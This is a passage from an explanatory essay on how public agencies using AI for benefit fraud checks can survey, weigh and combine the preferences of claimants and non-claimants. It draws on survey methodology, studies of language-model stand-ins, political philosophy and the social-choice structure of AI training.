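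Fitting a straight line through all six levels avoids having to choose a reference level. For each 10% cut in the wait, the line rises by 2.1 points among claimants and 3.7 points among non-claimants, so the effect is about 40% smaller for claimants. None of these ratios is precise, because the published effects are rounded and have margins of error of about 3 points. Claimants appear to care less about speed, but an agency shouldn't build the figure of one half into a formula.

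### Unfamiliar systems and missing people

In CDEI's 2023 survey, 95% of people had heard of AI and 66% said they could explain it at least partly. But most people in the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey had not heard of AI being used to assess benefit eligibility, so how the survey described it may have shaped their answers. Claimants may be no better informed, since an agency need not tell them that a model has flagged their claim.

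To check that claimants understand the question, the agency can ask a few of them to explain it in their own words before the survey starts. It can also give different descriptions to random halves of the sample. With 500 claimants, though, the difference between the halves has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, so this would detect only large effects of wording.

CDEI interviewed 4,225 people online and another 209, who had very low digital familiarity, by telephone. In the telephone group, 46% disagreed that all groups benefit equally from data use, compared with 32% of the public. Some of that difference could come from speaking to an interviewer rather than filling in a form, but an online survey alone would have missed most of the telephone group.

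People who have stopped claiming are harder to find. A survey of current claimants leaves out anyone who gave up for fear of a false fraud accusation, which Dong and colleagues think more likely when a system has a name like "FraudCaster". If a fifth of entitled people don't claim, and half of current claimants approve of the system, approval among everyone entitled could be anywhere from 40% to 60%, and interviewing more current claimants wouldn't narrow that range.

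An agency can use its records to identify people who withdrew an application, failed to answer a review or left the benefit. Tomlinson and colleagues surveyed former as well as current Universal Credit claimants, which includes some of these people. People who never applied don't appear in the records, but advice centres and food banks may be able to reach some of them. An agency planning a new tool could also choose its sample before the launch and follow the same people afterwards, so that people who leave the benefit stay in the survey.

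Even well-run surveys get no answers from most of the people they try to reach. For Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 87% of the invited panel members took part, but the response rate was 3% once everyone who had refused to join the panel or dropped out of it was counted. Weighting can correct for known differences such as age, but not for a reluctance to deal with institutions, which may be common among people who have had trouble with a benefits agency.

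### Asking someone else

Non-claimants in the experiments misjudged what claimants wanted, even when they could earn money for a correct guess. Caseworkers, charities and relatives may make the same mistake if an agency asks them to speak for affected people, who are hard to reach.

Power may make people worse at seeing things from another person's point of view. In *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* (2006), Galinsky, Magee and colleagues asked some participants to recall having power over somebody and others to recall somebody having power over them. Participants then drew a letter E on their own foreheads. In the high-power group, 33% drew it so that it looked right to themselves but backwards to an observer, compared with 12% in the low-power group. The evidence is shaky. *Many Labs 3* (2016), a replication project at 20 universities, repeated another experiment from the same paper and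 found almost no effect. Drawing a letter is also very different from predicting how someone would weigh a missed rent payment against a quicker decision.

Standpoint theory, which comes from feminist philosophy and sociology, holds that people's social position affects what they have the chance and the need to learn. A claimant has to understand what officials expect, because a mistake could cost them their income, while officials can do their jobs without knowing how a claimant gets through a week without money. In a related observation, W. E. B. Du Bois wrote in *The Souls of Black Folk* (1903) that Black Americans learned to see themselves through the eyes of white people as well as their own. Donna Haraway argued in *Situated Knowledges* (1988) that disadvantaged people's views still need critical examination, like anyone else's.

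The British experiment, in which claimants seemed to predict non-claimants better than the reverse, fits both theories, though the American rating study doesn't clearly show the same pattern. Claimants might also predict better simply because there are more non-claimants. If four in five people are non-claimants, everyone hears their opinions more often, even if power plays no part. However, Dong and colleagues found no credible evidence that knowing a claimant improved non-claimants' guesses. The explanation matters because more contact with claimants should help if officials merely lack information, but may do little if officials have no reason to pay attention.

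Caseworkers and advocates know much more than the average non-claimant, but the people they meet aren't typical. If 3% of claimants have been wrongly refused, and they are ten times as likely as other claimants to visit an advice centre, they will make up about 24% of its claimant visitors. An adviser who generalises from those visitors will think wrongful refusals are about eight times as common as they are. A caseworker who handles mostly straightforward claims could make the opposite mistake.

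People who care deeply about someone can still want something different from what that person wants. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) discusses autism, where carers and relatives may advocate medical treatment while autistic people want accommodations and less stigma. An agency that consulted only the carers would learn about a real need but could miss what autistic people themselves put first.

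The best measurements of how well proxies predict people's wishes come from medicine, where relatives often have to decide for patients who can't communicate. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) combined 16 studies in which patients and their relatives or other chosen proxies answered the same questions about hypothetical treatments. The proxies predicted the patients' answers correctly 68% of the time. They were no more accurate when the patient had picked them or had discussed treatment with them beforehand.

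An agency usually needs a group's overall view rather than each person's answer, and errors about individuals can cancel out in the total. If 50 of 100 patients want a treatment, and proxies misjudge 16 who want it and 16 who don't, they still predict 50. If all 32 errors run in the same direction, they predict 82 or 18. In the rating experiments, non-claimants' errors mostly ran in one direction, so asking more non-claimants wouldn't have helped.

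Proxies are still needed for people who cannot answer for themselves, such as some claimants with severe dementia. They are also a good source of questions. A caseworker may know that a form confuses people long before a survey designer thinks to ask about it. The agency should then ask claimants about the form instead of recording the caseworker's answer as theirs.

### Language models as stand-ins

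A newer substitute is to ask a language model to answer as thousands of invented people, such as a 45-year-old woman on a low income. Researchers call this silicon sampling. It takes minutes and costs little, and it seems most useful for groups that are hard to recruit.

In 2023, Wang and colleagues compared answers from four models with answers from 3,200 people. The study covered 16 identities, including racial groups, age groups and people with impaired vision. Some participants spoke for themselves and others imitated a group they didn't belong to. The researchers checked which set of human answers the models' answers resembled more.

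When asked what life is like for the group, models playing a person with impaired vision gave answers significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to group members' own answers in 18 of 24 comparisons. For models playing a non-binary person, it was 16 of 24. The effect largely disappeared for more constrained tasks, such as judging whether a message was offensive. Wang and colleagues attribute the effect to the training data, because text that names a group is often written by someone outside it. If that also holds for benefit claimants, a model playing a claimant may repeat the misconceptions the agency wants to correct.

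The models also gave a narrower range of answers than real members of each group, because their training rewards the most likely text. A hundred answers from GPT-4 typically covered only three of five possible positions. Making its output more random didn't solve this, because the text became incoherent before it became as varied as people's answers. Using names associated with Black Americans instead of the label "Black" often brought answers closer to what Black participants said, but the two still differed.

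Those models are now old, and the results of newer tests are more mixed. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared answers from four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, with real people's answers to two large surveys. When asked for the probability of each answer, most models closely reproduced the overall spread of American opinion. But no model predicted individual Americans' answers better than a simple table of what people with the same demographics usually say, which was right 58.9% of the time. On an international survey of values, the table scored about 39% and the best model 28%.

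Across the surveys, the models exaggerated differences between groups two- to fourfold. For example, political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' real answers about their confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the simulated answers. In 50–72% of cases, the group that held a view most strongly in the simulated answers differed from the one in the real surveys.

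A model can make members of a group too alike and also make the groups too different, so this is consistent with the finding that models flatten groups. In the British claimant experiment, being a claimant explained about 1% of the variation in ratings. If a simulation doubled the gap between claimants and non-claimants and halved the spread within each group, that share would rise to about 14%. An agency would then see two opposed groups, even though the real opinions of claimants and non-claimants overlap almost completely.

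*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) tested how accurately three leading models could answer as members of particular groups, using ten surveys from the US and Canada. The models' answers were less accurate than giving every group the survey's average answer. Accuracy was worse for people with low incomes, less education or no work, and for ethnic minorities. On some questions the models also erased real differences in people's access to services, which a benefits agency would want to know about.

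Other recent tests had similar results. Pew's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) found that synthetic surveys were especially inaccurate for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. Its companion chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), found that simulated respondents made some answers look nearly universal. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* describes earlier tests in which errors were within 4 points for the whole population but averaged 10 for subgroups and reached 30 for the smallest. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in that result, but independent studies found similar problems.

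An agency that wants to know which concerns go together needs more than answers that are right on average. A claimant with no savings may want speed, while one with no savings and a past wrongful refusal may want accuracy. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, measured how far real people were from the nearest simulated person across 100 questions. A score of 1 means the simulated people were as close as another sample of real people, and higher scores mean a worse match. On one American survey, six models scored between 1.20 and 1.28, while drawing each answer independently at random from the real totals scored 1.16. The random method had the advantage of using the survey's own data, and some stronger models matched or beat it, but none beat a statistical method that also copied how answers were correlated.

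The best results for simulation come from models given a lot of information about each person. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The latest version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5 to predict participants' answers that it hasn't been shown.

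| Basis of the prediction | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Model given demographics | 60.4% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% |
| Model given the interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| Person's own answers two weeks earlier | 79.5% |

Predictions from demographics were barely more accurate than guessing the most common answer. Using interview and survey answers together closed about two-thirds of the gap between that guess's accuracy and how consistently people repeated their own answers. It also roughly halved most of the measured distortions, such as too little variety. But it didn't improve predictions of what people did with real money in economic games, which is a concern if an agency wants to know how claimants would weigh money now against a risk of losing it later.

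*From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) likewise found that giving models about 175 real answers per person reduced errors in the distribution of retirement attitudes by an average of 29%, compared with using demographics alone. But an agency has to recruit and question claimants before it can simulate them this way, and it could ask them its main question then. The method could still save time later if the agency wants a rough idea of how the same people would react to a new proposal, but it doesn't help the agency learn what people who never agreed to an interview want.

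Simulated respondents are more useful for trying out a questionnaire, where a mistake does little harm. Before relying on them for anything else, an agency could test them on Dong and colleagues' data, which are publicly available. The simulation should at least predict claimants' answers better than the pooled average does.

### AI summaries of consultations

Public consultations let people raise points that no survey designer thought of, but officials may have to read thousands of responses. In the UK government's Consult tool, a language model suggests themes, officials check and edit them, and the tool then sorts the responses by theme. In its first live use, in 2025, it processed more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish Government consultation on cosmetic procedures. Officials also read every response, and the government reported that their results and the tool's were nearly identical.

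Overall agreement can be close even when a tool misses rare points. If 20 of 2,000 responses mention that a phone line doesn't work for deaf people, a tool that misses all 20 still sorts 99% of responses correctly on that theme. Spot checks may also miss the mistake, because an official who reads 100 responses at random has about a 36% chance of seeing none of the 20.

Tests aimed at minority views give more reason for concern. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), Zhu and colleagues collected opinions on ten questions from 3,000 people and had 4,500 people judge summaries of those opinions. They used the judgements to evaluate 18 language models and found that the models persistently underrepresented minority positions. Newer models may do better. *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives* (Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that human-written summaries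 also failed to represent different perspectives fairly.

Part of the problem is that a one-page summary of 2,000 responses has to leave things out, and it tends to keep what most people said. An agency can ask the tool for a separate summary of claimants' responses and a list of every distinct point, however few people made it. Officials should read all the responses that the tool couldn't place in a theme, since these are likely to include any unexpected problems. The number of people who made a point is a poor measure of how common the view is, because people choose whether to respond and campaigns can send hundreds of identical letters. But a single response may be enough to show that the phone line excludes deaf claimants.

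### What a survey report should publish for each group

- How many members of the group answered, how the researchers recruited them, and how many people refused or dropped out.
- The group's full spread of answers as well as its average, with a margin of error.
- The gap between the group and everyone else, with its own margin of error.
- The exact question and description of the system, including the current waiting time and error rate.
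- The weights behind the national figure, and any statistical model used to estimate the group's answers.
- For conjoint experiments, the marginal means and the reference level of each feature.
- Which affected people the survey could not reach, such as those who gave up claiming, and how far their answers could change the result.
- Any answers that came from proxies or language models, kept separate from those of the group itself.

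## Should affected people's preferences count for more?

Once an agency knows what claimants and non-claimants each want, it still has to decide how much each group's answers should count. It could count every person equally, but in the earlier example with 20 claimants and 80 non-claimants, that leaves claimants four times as far from what they want as non-claimants are. Several philosophers have defended giving more influence to people with more at stake. Most of them were considering votes rather than surveys, so their arguments need some adapting.

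### Influence in proportion to stakes

The all-affected principle gives a say in a decision to everyone whose interests the decision affects, and to nobody else. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, note that many people like it for its simplicity. On its own, the principle gives claimants little advantage, because a fraud threshold also affects taxpayers and the principle doesn't settle how much say each group should have. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, a critique, adds that if people's right to take part depends on their interests, it is far from obvious that they should all have an equal right.

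Brighouse and Fleurbaey, in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), argue that people should have power over a decision in proportion to what they stand to gain or lose from it. Equal votes suit a general election, where citizens have roughly similar amounts at stake, but suit narrower decisions less well. In the earlier example of a stricter fraud check, the 20 claimants who each lose £50 must accept the choice of 80 people it hardly affects. Brighouse and Fleurbaey think this shows the 20 less respect, even though everybody had one vote.

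They also argue that if each vote counts in proportion to how much the voter stands to gain or lose, and people vote for their own interests, the option with the larger total benefit always wins.

In *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, Angell and Huseby (2020) derive a similar rule from the idea that people should have some control over their own lives. They imagine three people voting on three proposals. Each proposal matters enormously to a different person, who supports it, and slightly to the other two, who oppose it. If votes are equal, all three proposals fail two to one, so everybody loses the vote they care about most. All three pass if votes are weighted in proportion to stakes.

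A stake in this sense is an effect on someone's life. Brighouse and Fleurbaey say that feeling strongly about an issue doesn't by itself give someone a stake in it, so a non-claimant who is furious about benefit fraud gets no extra influence. A survey that asks how strongly people feel therefore doesn't measure stakes.

According to *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, the most common objections to the principle are all claims that it is unworkable. For example, nobody could list everyone affected by a trade treaty. A benefits agency has an easier task because it knows who its claimants are and can estimate how much a wrongful refusal harms them.

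### Priority to the worse off

A loss of £50 usually does more harm to a poor person than to a rich one. If the value of an extra pound is inversely proportional to income, losing £50 on an income of £10,000 a year is as bad as losing £250 on £50,000. Prioritarians go further and hold that even equally large harms matter more when they fall on people who are already badly off. Brighouse and Fleurbaey's method of measuring stakes can include any degree of this priority.

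Angell and Huseby object that people disagree about what justice requires and should settle the matter democratically, but giving the worse off extra votes assumes one answer before anyone has voted. This is a serious problem for a benefits agency, because nobody elected its officials to decide how much extra weight to give a poor person's loss. It is less serious if ministers or Parliament set that weight in public.

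Brighouse and Fleurbaey's formula starts from how much a decision changes each person's situation, so a poor pensioner who will never claim Universal Credit would have little say over its fraud checks. Critics also object that a badly-off person whom a decision barely affects could get more say than a comfortable person whose plans depend on it, but that would be a fault in a rule that gave people extra votes just for being poor.

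### What claimants know

Claimants also know things that other people don't. For example, a family that loses Universal Credit can lose free school meals too, which somebody who has never claimed may not realise when a survey asks about wrongful refusals.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey don't think people should get extra votes for knowing more. They reject John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people several votes each, because knowing more doesn't make people any more inclined to look after others' interests. If knowledge of the benefits system earned people extra weight, DWP's fraud investigators would have a claim to it too. Brighouse and Fleurbaey think experts should influence a decision by persuading others. On this view, an agency should find out what claimants know and tell everyone else before asking them anything.

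This works only if claimants can persuade people in a debate. Respondents to an ordinary survey never meet, and the experiments found that non-claimants misjudged claimants even when they were offered money for accuracy. An agency can partly make up for this by using claimants' accounts to estimate the harm of a wrongful refusal. If the harm is really £2,000 rather than £500, claimants' stakes are four times as large, and they gain influence because of the harm rather than their expertise.

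### Preferences about what other people should get

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in a 1976 article in The New York Review of Books, distinguished personal preferences, which are about one's own life, from external preferences, which are about what other people should get. Suppose a town has too little medicine, and healthy racists want white patients to have it. If officials count those wishes, a Black patient's chance of treatment depends partly on what the neighbours think of Black people. Dworkin concluded that officials who count everybody's preferences in order to treat people as equals must leave out external preferences.

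Dworkin would also leave out kind preferences about what other people get. If people who never swim want the town to build a pool because they admire athletes, counting their wish means each swimmer benefits from someone else's preference as well as their own. Dworkin's *Is There a Right to Pornography?* (1981) gives the example of Sarah, whose many admirers want her preferences to count double. If officials try to satisfy the admirers, a rule meant to count everyone equally ends up favouring Sarah.

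This would drastically affect surveys about benefits. In Dong and colleagues' rating experiments, non-claimants who gave their own view read that "someone else in your city" was applying. Their answers were therefore almost entirely external, except where they were thinking of their tax bill or of claiming one day. A strict follower of Dworkin would discard most of what they said, however generous, along with claimants' opinions about how the agency should treat other claimants.

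That seems to go too far. A taxpayer who wants nobody to be wrongly refused is expressing a view about justice, and democracies depend on people having such views. But officials can consider that view as an argument instead of adding it to a tally of preferences, because whether wrongful refusals are unjust doesn't depend on how many people object to them. Dworkin himself says that a more equal society is better even if its citizens prefer inequality.

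### What British polls show about attitudes to claimants

Recent British polls suggest that opinions about benefits contain external preferences, though the polls didn't cover AI. In July 2026, Ipsos asked 998 adults why more people of working age were claiming disability benefits (*Over a third of Britons back getting people into work*, 2026). Of these, 46% thought more people were trying to cheat by claiming false health conditions, and 43% thought health benefits were given out too easily, up 8 points since March 2025. When asked about priorities for the benefits system, 32% chose value for taxpayers, 32% chose a reliable safety net, and only 14% chose treating claimants with respect and dignity.

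A belief that cheating is common isn't itself an external preference. Somebody could want strict checks because they overestimate fraud, without thinking any less of claimants. An agency could test this by telling a random half of respondents the measured rate of overpayment. If those told the rate want weaker checks than the other half, part of the demand for strictness came from a factual mistake.

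Opinions about who deserves help are closer to what Dworkin had in mind. *Attitudes to welfare* (de Vries and Baumberg Geiger, 2026) analyses a long-running survey of British attitudes. In 2025, 49% of people wanted the government to spend more on disabled people who cannot work, and 7% wanted it to spend less. Spending on unemployed people is much less popular. Among those who opposed more spending on benefits for the poor, 67% wanted less spending on unemployed people but only 11% wanted less on disabled people.

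Suppose 10 disabled claimants and 10 unemployed claimants want faster payments equally strongly, but the agency can speed up payments for only one group. Counting only the claimants' wishes gives a tie. If 40 of the 80 non-claimants side with the disabled claimants and 6 with the unemployed ones, counting everyone's wishes gives 50 to 16. The agency may have a good reason to help disabled people first, because a delay may do them more harm, but that reason doesn't depend on how popular they are.

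Public views of claimants are mixed. Davies, Evans and Cross (2025) surveyed 4,000 UK adults for *Stigma in the System* and sorted the non-claimants into five types. The two types with the most negative views of claimants made up 42% of non-claimants. Yet 71% of all respondents said people shouldn't feel ashamed of claiming what they are entitled to.

Personal and external motives can also be impossible to separate. Someone may want strict checks both to save tax and because they despise claimants, and may not know which matters more. Dworkin says a society can either ignore all such mixed preferences or refuse to let them justify serious harm to anyone. He prefers the second approach for restrictions on pornography. Applied to benefits, that approach would let the public's wish for strictness justify asking claimants for one more document, but not refusing them rent money.

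Better questions could separate some of the motives. A survey could ask how many wrongful refusals people would accept in unemployment benefits and in the state pension if the payment, fraud rate and time saved were the same. If people accepted 10 per 100 for unemployed people and 3 for pensioners, neither tax nor speed could explain the difference, and it would probably reflect what they thought of the two groups.

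### Taxpayers, future claimants and Parliament

Taxpayers pay for benefits, so they have a personal stake in how many wrong claims an agency approves. Brighouse and Fleurbaey point out that some old voting systems excluded people without property, partly on the theory that only taxpayers had a stake in politics. Those systems were wrong to ignore everyone else's stake, but it would also be wrong to ignore that of taxpayers.

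Each taxpayer's share is small, however. DWP's savings target of £14.6 billion comes to about £265 for each adult in the UK, and a single person over 25 can lose more than that by missing one month of Universal Credit. If people have influence in proportion to their stakes, the whole £14.6 billion still counts and many small gains can outweigh a few large losses, but taxpayers don't prevail merely because there are more of them.

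Some non-claimants will claim in the future. Suppose 5% of the 80 non-claimants will claim before the agency next reviews its threshold. Together, the 80 then have as much at stake as 4 current claimants, far less than the 20 who claim now. If the rule will last for decades and 40% of them will claim at some point, they have as much at stake as 32 claimants. The argument from future claims is therefore much stronger for a law than for a setting that staff revisit every year.

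Even so, what people say now may be a poor guide to what they'll want when they claim. Among non-claimants, the most financially insecure of Davies and colleagues' five types had highly negative views of claimants and felt forgotten by the system, yet they may be among the next to claim. An agency that wants to protect future claimants could learn more from people who started claiming in the past few months.

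Another objection is that voters have already elected a legislature to decide whose interests count. Parliament sets the conditions for each benefit, and an agency that gave claimants' views extra weight could quietly undo a compromise Parliament had reached. This is a good reason for officials not to change who qualifies or how much they receive. But Parliament doesn't usually decide whether a model should flag claims at a score of 50 or 80, so somebody in the agency has to choose. Giving everybody's answer equal weight would also be the agency's decision. Officials can publish how they weighed the groups so that Parliament can overrule them.

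### Lowered expectations, strategic answers and disagreement

People who have been treated badly for a long time may come to expect little. Brighouse and Fleurbaey find it hard to say how a democracy should respond when, for example, women support decisions that keep them subordinate. The same could be true of claimants. In Davies and colleagues' survey, 49% of current claimants said the system made them feel they didn't deserve any money, and 64% felt it was trying to catch them out. Some claimants try to distance themselves from the stereotype of the undeserving claimant, and this might lead them to support harsh checks on others.

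Low expectations would mostly make claimants too easy to satisfy. Low expectations are therefore a better reason to distrust a survey in which claimants say a system is fine than to dismiss their complaints. If people who expect little still object to a system, people who expect more would probably object too.

Claimants might also exaggerate to influence the result, and extra weight makes exaggeration more effective. In the earlier example, claimants who all answered 0 instead of 2 would lower the average by 0.4 if they count for 20% of the total, but by 1.0 if they count for half. Non-claimants could exaggerate in the other direction. This problem comes from averaging numbers. Brighouse and Fleurbaey note that when people choose between two options and the weights are fixed in advance, nobody gains by answering dishonestly.

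Claimants also disagree with each other, as the YouGov survey about speed and accuracy showed. If an agency treats claimants as one group and gives them double weight, the majority who put accuracy first take influence away from people who can't wait. This is a reason to estimate stakes for smaller groups, such as claimants with no savings, but not to merge claimants with the general public, who disagree among themselves at least as much.

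### Patients or the public?

Health economists have argued about a similar problem for decades. To value a state of health on the scale described earlier, where 1 is full health, they can ask patients in that state or ask members of the public to imagine it.

Patients and the general public can value the same state of health very differently. In *The Utility of Different Health States as Perceived by the General Public* (1978), David Sackett and George Torrance reported that the public valued life on dialysis at 0.39, while dialysis patients valued it at 0.56. Later evidence is mixed. A 2006 meta-analysis by Dolders and colleagues found no significant difference overall between the values given by patients and the public, while a 2010 meta-analysis by Peeters and Stiggelbout found that patients tended to give higher values.

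Higher values for a health state don't always help patients. Suppose a health service pays up to £20,000 for each year of full health gained, and two treatments each cost £10,000 a year. One keeps dialysis patients alive, and the other gives full health to people who would otherwise need dialysis.

| Whose values | Gain from a year of life on dialysis | Cost per healthy year | Gain from a year free of dialysis | Cost per healthy year |
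|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 0.39 | £25,600 | 0.61 | £16,400 |
| Patients | 0.56 | £17,900 | 0.44 | £22,700 |

The health service would pay only for the treatment that frees people from dialysis if it used the public's values, and only for the treatment that keeps them alive on dialysis if it used the patients'. Patients say their lives are better than outsiders imagine, so ending their dialysis looks less worthwhile when the service uses their values.

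One argument for using the public's values is that healthy people have no reason to favour one disease over another. Those who favour patients' values reply that healthy people imagine the shock of becoming ill and overlook how well they would adapt. Some adaptation is a real improvement, such as learning to get around in a wheelchair, but some is closer to giving up hope. Menzel, Dolan and colleagues (2002) argue in *The Role of Adaptation to Disability and Disease in Health State Valuation* that the two kinds should be treated differently.

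Official bodies differ on whose values to use. NICE uses the public's values, and an expert panel convened by the US government recommended the same approach in 1996. Sweden's drug subsidy agency said in its 2003 guidelines that it preferred values from people living with the condition. Some economists favour a compromise in which members of the public learn how patients adapt before giving their answers.

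Adaptation may matter for benefits too. A claimant who has got used to borrowing from relatives during long waits may say that waiting isn't so bad. The agency could then conclude that faster payments are worth little, although the relatives are still short of money. This might partly explain why claimants in the conjoint experiment cared less about speed than non-claimants did, but the experiment didn't test it. An agency could check by asking people how much speed matters to them in their first month of claiming, before they have adapted.

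The parallel isn't exact. Health services mainly use these values to divide a budget between treatments, and patients usually have no legal right to a particular treatment, whereas people who meet the conditions for a benefit have a right to it.

### What a legal entitlement rules out

Asking people how many wrongful refusals they would accept in return for faster decisions treats an entitlement as something they can trade. Even if 95% of claimants would accept the trade, they can't give up the entitlement of someone the agency wrongly refuses. Dworkin describes rights as "trumps", meaning that officials must respect a right even when they correctly believe that violating it would make the community as a whole better off.

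Taken literally, this could make every benefits system unlawful, because every system makes mistakes. In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, careful staff who checked every claim still wrongly refused 95 people. A person paid ten days late has also gone without something the law entitles them to. An entitlement therefore can't guarantee that there will be no errors. A more workable reading is that somebody must decide each claim on its own evidence, honestly trying to get it right, and that the agency must correct its mistakes.

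This reading still rules out some of the options in the example. With automatic refusal at a threshold of 50, the agency would refuse 200 people to save time while expecting 160 of them to be entitled. With a threshold of 80, half of the refusals would be wrong. Survey support would not make either policy acceptable, just as public approval could not have made Robodebt's unlawful debts lawful.

British law sets other limits. Claimants can ask DWP to reconsider most benefit decisions and can then appeal to an independent tribunal. Equality law forbids agencies from putting a protected group, such as an ethnic minority, at a particular disadvantage without adequate justification. Data protection law lets people contest significant decisions made entirely by a machine.

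Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, propose a similar structure for AI systems in general. They treat lawfulness, honesty and factual accuracy as constraints that a system may not trade for better performance, and use people's differing preferences to settle the remaining choices. A benefits agency could likewise discard unlawful settings first and then ask people about the rest.

| Matter | What the law settles | What preferences can help decide |
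|---|---|---|
| Deciding claims | Each claimant who meets the conditions is entitled to the benefit | Whether staff use AI to help them, if they decide just as accurately either way |
| Fraud checks | No unjustified disadvantage for protected groups | Which lawful threshold to use |
| Waiting | No unreasonable delay | Whether to spend spare money on speed or accuracy |
| Mistakes | A right to reconsideration and appeal | Whether people can explain a problem by phone, online or in person |

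The choice between thresholds of 80 and 50, with staff checking flagged claims, would still be open. It affects claimants directly and the general public through public spending, so both groups should have a say that reflects what they stand to lose. If explaining a problem by phone costs the agency no more than doing it online, non-claimants have almost nothing at stake, so the agency can let claimants choose.

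## How can one setting serve groups that disagree?

Once an agency knows what each group wants and how much each should count, it needs a rule for turning those preferences into one setting. In the earlier invented example, 80 non-claimants would each accept 10 extra false rejections per 100 claims, and 20 claimants would each accept 2. The table shows the setting that each of five rules would produce from these preferences.

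| Rule | Setting | Non-claimants' distance from what they want | Claimants' distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote or median | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Pooled average | 8.4 | 1.6 | 6.4 |
| Equal weight for each group | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Each claimant counts five times | 5.6 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| Pooled average, but within 3 of what claimants want | 5 | 5 | 3 |

An agency with 100,000 claims a year would wrongly refuse 5,000 more people at a setting of 10 than at 5.

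### What each rule assumes

The median gives the smallest possible total distance from the 100 people's answers, 160 points compared with 256 for the pooled average. It is therefore better if twice the distance does twice the harm, while the average is better if twice the distance does four times the harm. Exaggeration doesn't affect the median, because a non-claimant who answers 15 instead of 10 doesn't change the middle answer. But whoever picks the sample has great power over the median, which is 10 with 49% claimants and 2 with 51%.

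People can shift the average by exaggerating, and the larger group can shift it further. If every non-claimant answered 12 instead of 10, the average would be exactly 10, which is what they actually want. Claimants could lower the average by only 0.4 by exaggerating.

Giving each group equal weight has the same effect here as counting each claimant four times. A group's size then has no effect on its influence, which is hard to defend if one group has a million members and another has fifty. The result also depends on who defines the groups. Splitting non-claimants into workers and pensioners who both want 10 would raise the setting from 6 to 7.3, while instead splitting claimants into disabled and unemployed people who both want 2 would lower it to 4.7.

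Counting each claimant five times relies on an estimate of how much more claimants have at stake. Any such estimate will be rough, but the setting depends on it. A weight of three would give a setting of 6.6, and a weight of ten would give 4.3. An official who wants a particular setting can choose the weight that produces it, so the agency should publish the weight and the reasons for it before it sees the survey results. *The urban right to AI* (2026), which is about AI in public spaces, similarly argues for specifying in advance when public bodies may combine people's judgements.

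The last rule in the table adds a welfare floor, a limit on how badly a person or group may fare. An agency could abuse this by announcing a limit that has no effect, such as a promise to stay within 7 points of what claimants want when the pooled average is already 6.4 points away. Claimants could abuse it too by all answering 0, which would lower the setting from 5 to 3, a much bigger change than exaggeration would make to the average. It would be safer to define the limit by measured harm, such as how many days people go without money, than by what people say they want.

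No setting is within 3 points of what both groups want, because claimants would need a setting of 5 or less and non-claimants one of 7 or more. The smallest maximum distance that works for both groups is 4 points, which requires a setting of 6. A setting of 5 would leave non-claimants further from what they want than claimants, so the agency would have to argue that claimants' greater stakes justify the difference.

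A compromise may be easier to find if the survey also asks which settings people could accept. If claimants could accept anything up to 5 and non-claimants anything from 4 upwards, both groups could accept 4 or 5, though neither is anyone's first choice. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, tried something similar with chatbot answers in Malaysia. Each of 107 prompts had three answers, which three of the 20 participants judged. For 79% of prompts, picking one winner meant discarding another answer that at least two of the three raters had accepted.

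Raters accepted 65% of all the answers. If they had accepted that many at random, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support. So the study shows that people often accept more than one answer, but the 79% figure isn't evidence that the discarded answers reflect the views of distinct groups.

### The voting rules hidden in AI training

Developers who train chatbots on human feedback also combine conflicting preferences. Typically, they show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They use these choices to train a model that scores answers, then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. An agency that uses such a chatbot to advise claimants also adopts the developers' way of combining preferences.

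Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that training AI on raters' preferences resembles a voting rule called the Borda count. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, it ranks answers by their Borda score, which is how often people prefer an answer to a randomly chosen alternative. Suppose the answers were settings of 10, 6 and 2, and the 80 non-claimants and 20 claimants each preferred whichever was closer to what they want. The scores would be 80%, 50% and 20%, so 10 would win. Some developers replace every split between raters with the majority's choice before training, which removes the claimants' 20% from the data.

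Whoever writes the options can change the winner. Suppose raters choose between a fast service, which 80% prefer, and a careful one. Each option's score is the average share of raters who prefer it to each of the other options. Someone then adds four slightly worse-worded copies of the careful option. Everyone prefers the original to its copies, so its score rises from 20% to 84% and it overtakes the fast service, although nobody has changed their mind. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to near-copies, but someone must still decide when two answers count as nearly the same.

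Training a model on pooled feedback can affect people's welfare exactly as if the model picked a rater at random for each question and did what that rater would do. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) prove this under certain assumptions in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. If claimants are 20% of raters, the effect is as if the model followed their preferences in about a fifth of the cases where they disagree with the other raters.

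*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a system trained to pick the highest-scoring answer every time will always give the larger group's preferred answer, even if the split is 50.1% to 49.9%. A model that reproduces the raters' choices in proportion still reflects the minority some of the time, but the harder developers then push it towards high scores, the less influence the minority keeps.

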